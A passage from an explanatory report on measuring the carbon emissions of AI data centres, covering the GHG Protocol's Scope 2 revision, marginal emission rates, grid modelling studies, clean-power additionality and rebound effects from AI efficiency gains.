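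Supporters of hourly matching also argue that if certificates for a windless winter evening are scarce, their price will rise and reward batteries, flexible demand and clean plants that can run at any hour. Grid operators and associations in Europe and Britain have made similar points. Patterson cites several academic studies in which local hourly matching speeds up the decarbonisation of the wider electricity system. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google is putting the method into practice with "granular" certificates, which record the hour of generation.

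Critics often object that zero emissions would become harder to reach. A June 2026 open letter published by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, accepts this and calls it "a strength rather than a defect" (CATF, 2026). Its signatories expect companies that cannot reach zero cheaply to try other ways of cutting emissions and to report those efforts separately.

Many of the critics reject the premise of the accuracy argument. In their view, the market-based method describes the electricity a company bought, not the electricity it physically received, so the purchase needs no physical link to the consumption. The location-based method already covers the physical side. This position is coherent, but it makes the phrase "powered by 100% renewable energy" hard to justify, because most readers take it as a statement about physical supply.

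The other objections concern the resources that hourly matching requires and its effect on clean energy investment. Uptime Institute's *Scope 2 Guidance update* (2025), written for data-centre operators, says the hourly method is beyond the resources of most operators and electricity suppliers. It welcomes the changes to the location-based method but warns that the draft threatens operators' investments in unbundled certificates. It also says the companies that have to do the accounting were underrepresented in the working group. In *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol Opens Two Public Consultations*, the Clean Energy Buyers Association would accept optional matching but fears that a mandate could "unintentionally chill voluntary clean energy procurement". Apple, Amazon and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric similarly warned in a joint letter that tougher rules would slow companies'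 move to clean energy, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*.

The GHG Protocol accepts that annual purchases can be effective, and cheaper than hourly ones, in some circumstances, and it proposes to record their effects in a separate statement. Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest, since Amazon relied on unbundled certificates for more than half of its energy in 2023 and Google for none. Hourly matching is the better of the two market-based methods for describing the electricity a company plausibly used. Its effect on investment is less certain, and most of the critics' evidence would have to concern that effect.

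### The consultation and the board's change of direction

The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching as proposed, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Academics and non-profit groups were about evenly split. Deliverability had more support than opposition among academics, consultants and government institutions. The exemptions and the legacy clause had broad support.

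These percentages cover only the people who chose to respond, many of whom would have to pay for the change. They also don't show where respondents agree. Tim Mohin, chief executive of the GHG Protocol, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents want a more rigorous standard but disagree about its form.

At the board's meeting on 14 July 2026, its staff presented two theories of how buying clean power helps the climate. Under the first, purchases lead to new plants only if they match consumption in time and place and come from additional projects. Under the second, annual matching with few geographic limits keeps the market large, which channels more money into renewable energy. The staff suggested giving each theory its own metric, with its own permitted claims.

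A large majority of the board supported developing both metrics. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) calls this a "pulse-check poll" and records no formal decision on the item, although the organisation's later summary says the board "set that direction" in July. The working group has to settle the details, including whether companies must report both metrics, may choose between them, or must report only the stricter one. A reader who saw Google's 2023 factors of 366, 212 and 135 together could judge the company's purchases, but if both metrics were optional, most companies would have an obvious reason to publish the lowest figure, in this case 135.

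The GHG Protocol has also delayed the new Scope 2 standard, which it had expected to publish in late 2027. It is now merging its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization, and plans to hold the next consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, it advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

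Another standard-setter, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses corporate climate targets, may change company reports sooner. Its new net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now. But major energy users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. A company could then still claim 100% renewable electricity on an annual basis while disclosing a lower hourly percentage.

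### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

Researchers outside the companies can avoid the dispute over certificates by ignoring contracts. A Harvard team did this for 403 of the largest US data centres in a study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. The study's senior author describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026).

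No public list of sites exists, so the team compiled its own and checked each site against satellite images. It then estimated each site's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025 under several assumptions about how hard the machines were working. The central estimate for total electricity use is 82 TWh (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*), with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. Finally, the team assigned emissions to each site based on the mix of power plants in its regional grid. This gave a total of 25.7 Mt of CO2 a year, about as much as Denmark emits, with a range of 21 to 31 Mt.

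An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, gave much higher figures, which remain in circulation. It estimated that the same 403 sites used 93.66 TWh of electricity and emitted more than 52 Mt. It also found that this electricity was 52% more carbon-intensive than the US average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 560 grams. Dividing the published version's 25.7 Mt by its 82 TWh gives about 313 grams, 15% below the US average.

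| | Preprint | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 93.66 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Emissions | 52 Mt | 25.7 Mt |
| Emissions per kWh | about 560 g | about 313 g |
| Share from fossil fuels | almost 60% | 54% |

The estimate of electricity use fell by only an eighth, so most of the correction came from the emissions assigned to each kilowatt-hour. The fuel shares suggest that the later figure is more reliable. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 400, so the published mix of 15% coal and 38% gas would give about 300 grams, close to the study's result. The preprint's mix of 60% fossil fuels would produce its figure of 560 grams only if nearly all of the fossil power came from coal. Dominici's account does not explain the revision, but the revised results contradict the claim that large data centres run on unusually dirty electricity, since only about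 a quarter of their demand was in regions with dirtier electricity than the national average.

The range of 21 to 31 Mt reflects uncertainty about how heavily the machines were used. Both ends work out to about 310 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the range excludes uncertainty about the grid. The estimate also depends on the region over which grid emissions are averaged. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), which used a similar method, notes that a balancing authority can draw on plants in other states, so the emissions do not necessarily occur where the data centre stands. Northern Virginia's data centres share a balancing authority with a dozen other states, from New Jersey to Illinois. An average for Virginia alone, or one that accounted for power imported from neighbouring regions, would give them a different footprint. The published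 study's regional figures differ widely, and electricity in Wyoming has more than twice the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity in Oregon.

The team chose not to rely on companies' sustainability reports, and its regional averages give no credit for clean-power contracts. The 25.7 Mt is therefore a location-based figure, which helps explain why companies report much less. If contracts reduced the emissions of all 403 sites in the same proportion as Google's did in 2023, the total would be about 15 Mt with local hourly matching and 9.5 Mt with the market-based method. With the combined proportion for the five companies in Patterson's table, it would be 4.3 Mt. These totals are consistent with the Harvard result because they assign the same power plants' emissions differently. But if the data centres took credit for the contracts, the rest of the grids' emissions would have to be assigned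 to other customers.

### Gas plants built at data centres

A regional average is also inaccurate when a data centre generates its own electricity. Emissions from an operator's own turbines count as Scope 1 rather than Scope 2, and emissions from gas extraction and pipeline leaks count as Scope 3.

Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh a year. It can take this from a grid that emits an average of 160 grams per kilowatt-hour or from on-site gas turbines that emit 400 grams.

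| Source of the electricity | Scope 1 | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with certificates for all of it | 0 | 0.16 Mt | 0 |
| The operator's own turbines | 0.40 Mt | 0 | 0 |
| Another company's turbines, connected directly | 0 | 0.40 Mt | 0.40 Mt |

The last row assumes that the operator applies the turbines' own emission rate and holds no certificates. An operator that switched from the grid to its own turbines would cut its location-based Scope 2 emissions from 0.16 Mt to zero, but the emissions from supplying its electricity would rise to 0.40 Mt. Comparing only Scope 2 totals would therefore make the switch look like an improvement.

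Turbines that send no power to the grid have no effect on the grid's average emissions rate. An outside analyst who knew only the site's location and electricity use would multiply 1 TWh by 160 grams per kWh and report 0.16 Mt, less than half of what the turbines emit. The Harvard method would produce this error at any site with its own gas plant. The effect on the published total is probably small, because the study period ended in April 2025, when much of the on-site generating capacity was still being planned. The effect will grow if roughly 30% of new US data center capacity has its own generation, as planned. If the turbines do supply the grid, their emissions count toward the average, so part of them is attributed to the region's other customers.

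To include on-site generation in a per-prompt or per-token figure, a provider can add its Scope 1 emissions to its Scope 2 emissions before dividing by the electricity it used. Suppose a provider uses 10 TWh a year, with 9 TWh from the grid, covered by certificates, and 1 TWh from its own turbines. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions are zero, so a customer who received only that number would report no emissions from the electricity behind its AI use. Including the turbines' emissions gives 40 grams per kilowatt-hour. Also using the location-based method for the grid electricity raises the figure to 184 grams.

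## Estimating the emissions that new demand causes

A company's emissions report does not show how much less power plants would have emitted if the company had not built its data centres. To estimate this, an analyst compares the grid with and without the new demand. For a proposed data centre, the work has five steps:

1. Define the decision. Building a data centre is one decision, and running a batch of work tonight instead of tomorrow is another.
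2. Describe the world without it. If a state refuses a permit, the operator may build in another state, so the refusal moves the demand instead of removing it.
3. Choose a time horizon, from one night for a batch of work to 20 years or more for a data centre.
4. Model the grid with and without the demand, and subtract one emissions total from the other.
5. Repeat the calculation with other fuel prices, policies and construction speeds, and report the range of results.

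Running a grid model for every small decision would be impractical, so analysts often multiply the electricity used by a published marginal emissions rate. The rate is given in kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour, which is the same number as grams per kilowatt-hour.

### Short-run and long-run rates

A short-run marginal rate assumes that no plants open or close. Grid operators generally run the plants with the lowest running costs first, so the cheapest plant with spare capacity meets extra demand. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually have no spare capacity, so this is usually a gas or coal plant. Analysts can use a computer model to identify the plant that responds, or estimate the rate from records of hourly changes in emissions and demand. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Avoided Emission Rates Generated from AVERT* (2024) gives approximate short-run rates for US regions from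 2007 to 2023.

A long-run marginal rate also includes the plants that companies build or close because of the demand. Analysts calculate it with a capacity expansion model, which looks for the cheapest set of plants to build and run over the coming decades. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, used a public US model called ReEDS. They ran it once as a baseline and once with 5% more demand in every hour from 2024 onward, then calculated:

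long-run rate = extra emissions over 20 years ÷ extra electricity over 20 years

They discounted both quantities by 3% a year, so earlier years count for more, and calculated a separate rate for each hour of the year.

To test the rates, they designed 31 patterns of added demand, some mostly by day and others mostly by night. They used the model to simulate 20 years with each pattern and compared the increase in emissions with each rate's prediction. The typical error was 131 kilograms per MWh for the long-run rate, 201 for the grid average and 476 for the short-run rate.

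The short-run rate was too high for every pattern of demand. For demand spread across all hours, like a data centre's, it was 756 kilograms per MWh, against 392 for the long-run rate. It assigned the new demand to existing coal and gas plants, whereas in the model the demand also led companies to build wind and solar farms. Recalculating the short-run rate for each future year, as the grid became cleaner, reduced its error only to 376. The grid average was more accurate only because two errors roughly cancelled. It wrongly counted existing hydroelectric and nuclear plants as supplying part of the new demand, and it underestimated new wind and solar.

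The choice of rate can change the assessment of a policy. The economist Stephen Holland and colleagues used a short-run rate of 591 kilograms per MWh to estimate the effect of US targets for electric vehicles. A reply by Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022), *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, put the long-run rate at 286 to 336 kilograms per MWh, or 200 to 286 if drivers charged mostly during the day.

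### Objections to long-run rates

Gagnon and Cole's test shows that the long-run rate summarises the ReEDS model's results better than the other two rates do, but it does not show that long-run rates predict real emissions. They used ReEDS both to calculate the rate and to produce the results it had to match, and they acknowledge that they tested only futures that unfolded as projected. If the model is wrong about the cost of solar panels or the next government's policies, the rate will be wrong too. Their projection dates from 2020, before Congress cut back the tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025.

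The grid also takes time to respond, so an unexpected data centre may run for several years before it affects what anyone builds. Gagnon and Cole suggest using the short-run rate for those years and the long-run rate afterward. If a data centre runs for 20 years and the grid takes five years to respond, their rates give an average of (5 × 756 + 15 × 392) ÷ 20 = 483 kilograms per MWh, ignoring discounting.

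Hanes, An and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods*, object that a long-run rate is calculated as if the new demand were the only change to the grid. In practice, many data centres are competing for the same gas turbines and grid connections. The rate is also the same for a load of any size, although the first gigawatt may lead to a different mix of power plants from the fiftieth.

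The table applies each rate to a data centre that uses 1 TWh a year. The grid average comes from EPA's *Summary Data* (2025).

| Rate | Per MWh | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| US grid average, 2023 | 350 kg | 0.35 Mt |
| Long-run marginal | 392 kg | 0.39 Mt |
| Five years short-run, then long-run | 483 kg | 0.48 Mt |
| Short-run marginal | 756 kg | 0.76 Mt |

### Rates in Texas, Louisiana and Wyoming

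The rates in this table do not fall in the same order everywhere. Hanes and colleagues compared the rates at four sites for machines that capture CO2 from the air, which, like data centres, use a lot of electricity. At the site in western Texas, wind farms generate much of the power, and the local average was only about 23 kilograms per MWh in modelled data for 2025. Both marginal rates were in the hundreds, because gas plants usually respond to extra demand there. An average for the wider region, based on EPA's generation data, was 437 kilograms per MWh. Using this regional average instead of the local one makes an attributional footprint about 19 times as large.

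In Louisiana, replacing the modelled local average with the wider regional average increased the estimated emissions of an all-electric plant. The increase was about twice as large with the long-run marginal rate, and about 3.6 times as large with the short-run rate. In Wyoming, where coal dominates generation, the marginal rates were below the average for much of the year, so marginal rates are not always higher or more cautious.

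Cambium, a public data set by Gagnon, provides projected emission rates for 18 regions of the contiguous United States through 2050.

### The grid with and without data-centre growth

A marginal rate describes a small change in demand, but the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) expects US data centres to add about 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030. For a change this large, analysts run a model of the whole grid with and without the growth.

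In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated the emissions caused by existing data centres. They calculated which coal, gas and oil plants would run in each hour from 2021 to 2025, then removed the data centres' demand and repeated the calculation. By 2025, data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of CO2 a month. The range is wide because operators do not publish how heavily they use their sites.

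The method assumes that the output of wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants is fixed, so it attributes all of the data centres' electricity to fossil-fuel plants. It estimates what would have happened if every data centre had switched off. If companies had never built the data centres, they might also have built fewer wind farms or closed more coal plants, and the method does not account for those changes.

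*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) measured how much new construction changes the result. The study added up to 150 GW of steady demand to a model by EPRI, whose members include electric utilities, first with only the plants of 2024 and then with new plants allowed. For 25 GW of demand, the model built 11.3 GW of solar, 7.5 GW of gas and 0.3 GW of wind. Beyond 50 GW, it built mostly gas.

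Allowing new plants cut the emissions per unit of added supply by up to 24%, much less than the 48% gap between Gagnon and Cole's two rates. Part of the reduction came from new gas plants, which are more efficient than the coal and older gas plants they replaced. Even with new plants, the added supply emitted more per megawatt-hour than the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues leave out emissions from backup generators, but this matters little up to 50 GW because the generators would have to replace less than 0.1% of the data centres' grid electricity.

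New power plants may not be built in time to meet new demand. Carter, King and colleagues (2026), in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, compared projections for fast data-centre growth with projections for the growth they had previously expected. In the projections, equipment shortages and queues for grid connections meant that the extra demand led to almost no extra plants by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants met 55% to 85% of it. By 2035, developers had time to build plants for the extra demand. These were mostly solar if clean technology was cheap and fossil fuels expensive, and mostly gas if the reverse was true. Power-sector emissions in 2035 were 6% to 13% higher than with the previously expected growth, although still below their 2024 level.

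In *Data Center Power Play*, Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) used ReEDS and found that data-centre growth would raise annual power-plant emissions by 229 Mt, or 19%, by 2035, and by 342 Mt in a case with higher growth. Their result is larger partly because they compared growth with no growth. Gas and coal would supply more than 60% of the added electricity. The report's figure of 90 GW of new gas plants by 2035 covers growth in all electricity demand, not just data centres. The authors' employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigns for clean energy.

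When Clemmer and colleagues restored the tax credits for wind and solar in their model, these sources met nearly all of the growth in data-centre demand after 2032. Gagnon and Cole had used the same model under earlier policies, so a long-run emissions rate can go out of date when a law changes.

| Study | Comparison | Effect on CO2 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Existing data centres or none, with plants fixed | 5–16 million tons more per month by 2025 |
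| NC State | Growth or no growth, including cryptocurrency mining | Up to 28% more in 2030 |
| Carter and colleagues | Fast or expected growth | 6–13% more in 2035 |
| Clemmer and colleagues | Growth or no growth | 19–29% more in 2035 |

The 28% comes from a university team whose work appears in NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills*. An earlier version, which Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues describe in *Data Center Growth Could Increase Electricity Bills 8% Nationally*, put the increase at 30%. The team also found that cheap gas lowers total emissions but raises the amount attributed to data centres. In the scenario without data centre growth, cheap gas plants replace coal plants. Adding data centres brings the idle coal plants back into use, so their emissions count as an effect of the data centres. When gas is expensive, renewables meet more of the new demand.

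Coal plants respond to new demand differently from place to place. In the university team's model, coal generation rebounds to supply Northern Virginia, while Texas relies mainly on gas. Clemmer and colleagues project that US coal generation will fall until 2029 and then stay roughly flat, because the remaining plants run more. They also report that many utilities cite data-centre demand as a reason to delay closing coal plants. Their model omits federal emergency orders that have kept at least six coal plants from retiring (Clemmer 2026, *Powering Data Centers with Clean Energy Could Avoid Trillions*). To attribute those plants' emissions to data centres, an analyst would have to show that the government would have let the plants close if demand had been lower.

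Some results follow directly from the assumptions. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models PJM, the grid that includes Northern Virginia. Renewable and storage capacity reaches 389 GW by 2040 with high computing demand and 229 GW if the AI boom ends. In every case, gas capacity stays the same because new gas plants would conflict with the model's decarbonisation goals, and coal plants close at the maximum permitted rate of 3 GW a year. The study shows how the region could supply data centres while cutting emissions, but it does not predict what utilities will build.

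The IEA expects renewables to provide about 45% of the additional electricity for data centres worldwide through 2035, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Gas generation would still rise by 220 to 285 TWh to meet data centres' demand.

### Moving work to another hour or region

Operators can delay some computing, such as training runs, or send it to another data centre. Suppose that 80% of a grid's electricity is clean at noon and 40% in the evening, and that gas plants emitting 400 kilograms per MWh supply the rest. Average emissions are then 80 kilograms per MWh at noon and 240 in the evening. An operator that uses these averages and moves 1 MWh of work from evening to noon reports 160 kilograms less. But if gas plants meet any extra demand at both times, they emit 400 kilograms less in the evening and 400 more at noon, so the total does not change. If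 solar farms were switching off at noon for lack of demand, the move would cut emissions by 400 kilograms.

This kind of reported saving could become more common. The GHG Protocol's proposed Scope 2 rules would require companies with hourly consumption data to use hourly grid averages where free public ones exist, according to the UK Financial Reporting Council's *TAC Public Meeting November 2025 Paper 8* (2025).

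Scheduling work by hourly average emissions can increase total emissions. In Gagnon and Cole's model, the US grid had lower average emissions at night, when nuclear, hydroelectric and wind power made up more of the supply. But adding lasting demand during the day caused fewer emissions than adding it at night, because daytime demand led companies to build solar farms. An operator that moved work to the night for years could therefore report lower emissions while raising the total. Moving work for a single night would not affect what companies build, but doing so regularly might.

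Moving work between regions raises the same problem. EPA's average emission rates for 2023 were 244 kilograms per MWh in New England, 198 in most of California and 417 in much of the upper Midwest. Kay and colleagues found that gas plants meet almost all of the extra demand in New England and California, while coal plays an important part in the upper Midwest. Moving 1 MWh of work from New England to California would cut reported emissions by 46 kilograms but barely change total emissions. Moving it from the upper Midwest to California would cut reported emissions by 219 kilograms, but total emissions could fall by about 600 kilograms if a coal plant generated less as a result.

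Moving computing work to wherever electricity is cheapest to generate does not reliably reduce emissions. Kay and colleagues model this as a way to cut costs. In their data for 2025, coal units cost an average of $31 per MWh to run and gas units $47, so the cheapest spare electricity could come from coal.

### Whether clean-power purchases lead to new plants

A clean-power purchase is additional if it causes a plant to be built that otherwise would not be. Buying certificates from an old wind farm is unlikely to meet this test. A long-term contract is more likely to, because guaranteed income can help a developer borrow the money to build. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) models these incentives. In the model, a data-centre operator chooses among certificates, long-term contracts and a plant on its own site, and developers decide whether to build at financing costs that the model determines.

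Carter and colleagues report that corporate buyers contracted for about 130 GW of clean power between 2014 and 2025. Developers might have built some of those plants for other customers, so the total may overstate how much clean power the contracts added. Carter and colleagues project an increase in emissions and suggest that technology companies' purchases could offset part of it. They also say that these purchases probably led to some of the clean plants already in the projections, so subtracting all the purchases would count those plants twice.

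Their finding about the years to 2030 suggests that shortages and connection queues may prevent extra contracts, like extra demand, from producing extra plants. A new solar farm contracted to a technology company may have displaced another developer's project in the queue.

Companies disagree about which clean power purchases reduce emissions most. Besides matching their electricity use annually or hourly, they can buy clean power on the dirtiest grids. If a new solar farm replaces coal power that emits 1,000 kilograms of CO2 per MWh, it avoids 2.5 times as much CO2 per MWh as one that replaces gas power that emits 400. But if only 40% of the purchases on the coal grid are additional, meaning they add clean power that would not otherwise have been built, and all of those on the gas grid are, both avoid the same amount on average.

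The advocates have interests in the outcome. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* states that "an overwhelming body of academic research" finds little or no climate benefit from the proposed hourly rules. WattTime develops methods for calculating short-run rates, which companies need to target the dirtiest grids. David Patterson, who cites studies in favour of hourly matching, works for Google, which already buys power that way.

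The difference between short-run and long-run rates may explain part of the dispute. Gagnon and Cole note that a new solar farm affects the rest of the grid much as a cut in demand would, so the same rates can be used to estimate the emissions it avoids. With a single short-run rate for all hours, a megawatt-hour of solar power offsets the emissions from a megawatt-hour of data-centre demand. With the long-run rates from the electric-vehicle example, a megawatt-hour of demand spread like ordinary use adds 286 to 336 kilograms, while a megawatt-hour of mostly daytime solar output avoids only 200 to 286. The solar farm avoids less because it partly replaces other solar farms that developers would have built anyway.

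On this reasoning, annual matching with solar power doesn't cancel all of the added emissions, and clean supply at night is worth more. That supports hourly matching, but requiring it also makes each megawatt-hour more expensive, so a company with a fixed budget would buy less. The result also depends on the long-run model being right about how much solar power developers would have built.

### Reporting avoided emissions beside the inventory

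In October 2025, the GHG Protocol opened its Scope 2 consultation and, on the same day, a second one on consequential methods for estimating how actions such as clean-power purchases affect emissions. A separate working group, Actions and Market Instruments, is using the responses to write requirements for reporting these effects.

WattTime says that the Scope 2 working group had proposed including this kind of accounting in Scope 2. The Independent Standards Board instead released part of the proposal as the Marginal Impact Method, for use outside Scope 2. WattTime describes the calculation as simple and similar to the location-based method, but the company would still need a marginal rate. On Gagnon and Cole's figures, the short-run rate would give nearly twice the result of the long-run rate.

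According to GHG Protocol (2025), separate reporting is meant to keep companies' inventories consistent and comparable. Subtracting avoided emissions would make an inventory depend on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. A company that used 1 TWh from gas plants and paid for 1 TWh of solar power on a coal grid could then report minus 0.6 Mt, although the gas plants still emitted 0.4 Mt.

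Subtracting avoided emissions from an inventory can also count the same reduction twice. If a company's new wind farm replaces 1 TWh of gas power on the 100 TWh grid used earlier, total emissions fall from 16 to 15.6 Mt. The grid average falls too, so users' location-based inventories already add up to 15.6 Mt. If the company subtracted the 0.4 Mt reduction from its own inventory, the sum would be 15.2 Mt, less than the power plants emitted.

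The GHG Protocol leaves the organisations that set targets and disclosure rules to decide whether separately reported avoided emissions count toward a company's climate target.

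## Accounting for growth in use and savings elsewhere

How much a clean-power purchase cuts emissions depends on what would have happened without it. Two disputes about AI also depend on what would have happened otherwise: whether making AI more efficient lowers its total energy use, and whether AI prevents more emissions in the rest of the economy than it causes.

### Rebound and Jevons's paradox

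Suppose that engineers halve the energy a chatbot needs for each answer. If people ask the same number of questions, total energy use halves too. If cheaper answers lead them to ask more, part of the expected saving disappears. The rebound effect is the part that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If an improvement is expected to save 100 GWh but saves only 70, the rebound is 30%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which economists call Jevons's paradox. William Stanley Jevons described the effect for coal in 1865 and wrote that equating economical use of fuel with lower consumption was "a confusion of ideas" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

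Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the idea to AI and distinguish three economic forms:

- Direct rebound occurs when people use more of the product that became cheaper, such as a chatbot.
- Indirect rebound occurs when the improvement raises consumption of other products. A company that spends less on AI might spend the difference on business flights.
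- Economy-wide rebound occurs when the improvement changes production and growth so widely that energy use shifts even in industries that never bought the product.

The size of the rebound therefore depends on which forms the analyst counts. Luccioni and colleagues also use "rebound" in a looser sense than the formula's. One of their examples of economy-wide rebound is the renewable capacity that technology companies help finance through power contracts, which would lower emissions.

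In a simple model, direct rebound exceeds 100% when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that energy per task and price both halve, and that elasticity is constant. Use is then multiplied by 2 to the power of the elasticity, and total energy is multiplied by half that factor.

| Price elasticity | Tasks, compared with before | Total energy, compared with before | Rebound |
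|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 183% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the saving is 29% instead of the expected 50%, so the rebound is 41% of the expected saving. Total energy use rises only if the elasticity is above one.

The model assumes that the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it uses, but electricity is a small part of what AI costs. According to a reader's comment on Masley's blog post *Jevons’ Paradox*, which cites Epoch AI's work on training, power is about 10% of the cost of computing on AI chips. At that share, halving the electricity per task cuts the cost by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use then grows by 8%, total energy falls to 54% of its earlier level, and the rebound is 8%. The elasticity would have to exceed 13 for total energy to rise.

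This argument holds for a chip that does the same work at the same cost with less power. It is weaker for improvements that also save machine time, because hardware makes up much of the remaining cost. A smaller model, or software that lets each chip answer twice as many requests, cuts both the hardware cost and the electricity per request. Improvements of this kind produced most of Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. The first model fits these improvements better, provided that the company passes its savings on to customers.

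### Growth that would have happened anyway

Rebound includes only the extra use that an efficiency improvement caused. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 GWh one year. The next year, its energy per query halves, its queries quadruple, and it uses 200 GWh. An analyst who attributed all the growth in queries to the efficiency improvement would expect a saving of 50 GWh, find an increase of 100 GWh, and report a rebound of 300%.

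Now suppose that queries would have tripled anyway because the model had become more capable. Without the efficiency gain, the service would have used 300 GWh. The expected saving was therefore 150 GWh and the actual saving was 100 GWh, a rebound of 33%. If queries would have only doubled, the rebound was 100%. All three calculations use the same company records.

The effects of better models and greater efficiency are also hard to separate, because efficiency can make a better model affordable. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimated the training energy of 234 notable models and found exponential growth over about a decade, despite more efficient chips. Models also grew larger over that period, which the paper calls consistent with a "producer rebound", in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models. But competition might have led developers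 to train larger models even on inefficient chips, at greater expense, so the trend does not show how much of the growth efficiency caused.

### The argument over Jevons's paradox

Luccioni and colleagues were partly responding to a forecast by David Patterson and others that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink. They argue that efficiency alone may not reduce AI's total footprint, because companies have commercial reasons to do more computing as it gets cheaper. Their main evidence for direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. They also discuss effects outside data centres, such as AI-targeted advertising that leads people to buy more.

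The shipment figures have the same weakness as the chatbot's records, since nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold if they had been less efficient. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox holds only under certain conditions and that critics consider it too simple for technologies that spread through many industries. They also note that similar warnings about computing in the early 2000s proved wrong. Between 2012 and 2018, demand for computation grew exponentially while data centres' energy use rose by only about 5%, according to research that *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites. Efficiency gains can therefore offset rapid growth for years, although they have not done so recently.

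*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) suggests that AI might differ from earlier computing because a reasoning model can keep using more computation on a single problem, even though a person can read only so many answers in a day. The paper predicts that developers will use even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. But somebody still has to pay for that computation, so the prediction depends on how much more customers buy as computation gets cheaper.

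Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* cites the work of Luccioni and colleagues to argue that voluntary commitments are unlikely to be enough. The case for regulation does not require a rebound above 100%, because total energy use rises whenever use grows faster than efficiency, whatever caused the growth. The size of the rebound still matters for choosing a remedy. If the rebound is small, subsidising efficient chips would save most of the energy the subsidy's sponsors expect, but if it is large, the subsidy would save little unless the government also limited or taxed energy use.

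### Measured demand for AI services

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how AI use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from many companies. Several providers often sell the same open model at different prices, so the team could compare daily token sales while holding the model's quality constant.

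Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Taken at face value, this range includes both a partial rebound and a rebound above 100%. But much of the response comes from customers switching between providers, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, and that Jevons's paradox is unlikely in the short run.

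They do not rule it out over several years, because companies take time to build AI into their products. The estimate also covers only open models that developers buy by the token. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee rather than a price per query, so cheaper computing might reach them as a higher usage limit or a better model.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly finds that overall demand responds little to price. It also reports some evidence of Jevons's paradox for some models, which people used for many more tasks once they became very cheap and fast. But a cheap model can gain users from its competitors, so growth in its use is weak evidence of growth in total use.

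Falling prices also don't seem to explain most of OpenRouter's growth. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year, or roughly 25-fold over the same period. With an elasticity of 1.11, that fall would raise use about 36-fold. Other causes, such as new customers joining the marketplace, better models and the spread of agents that reread long texts, would have to account for the remaining factor of almost 400.

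This division is rough, because adjusting a price for capability treats a better model as a cheaper one. According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same in 2025 because customers moved to more capable models. Customers got much of the benefit of cheaper computing in the form of better answers. Whether that counts as rebound depends on whether they would have bought the better models at the old prices.

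### Falling energy per query and rising totals

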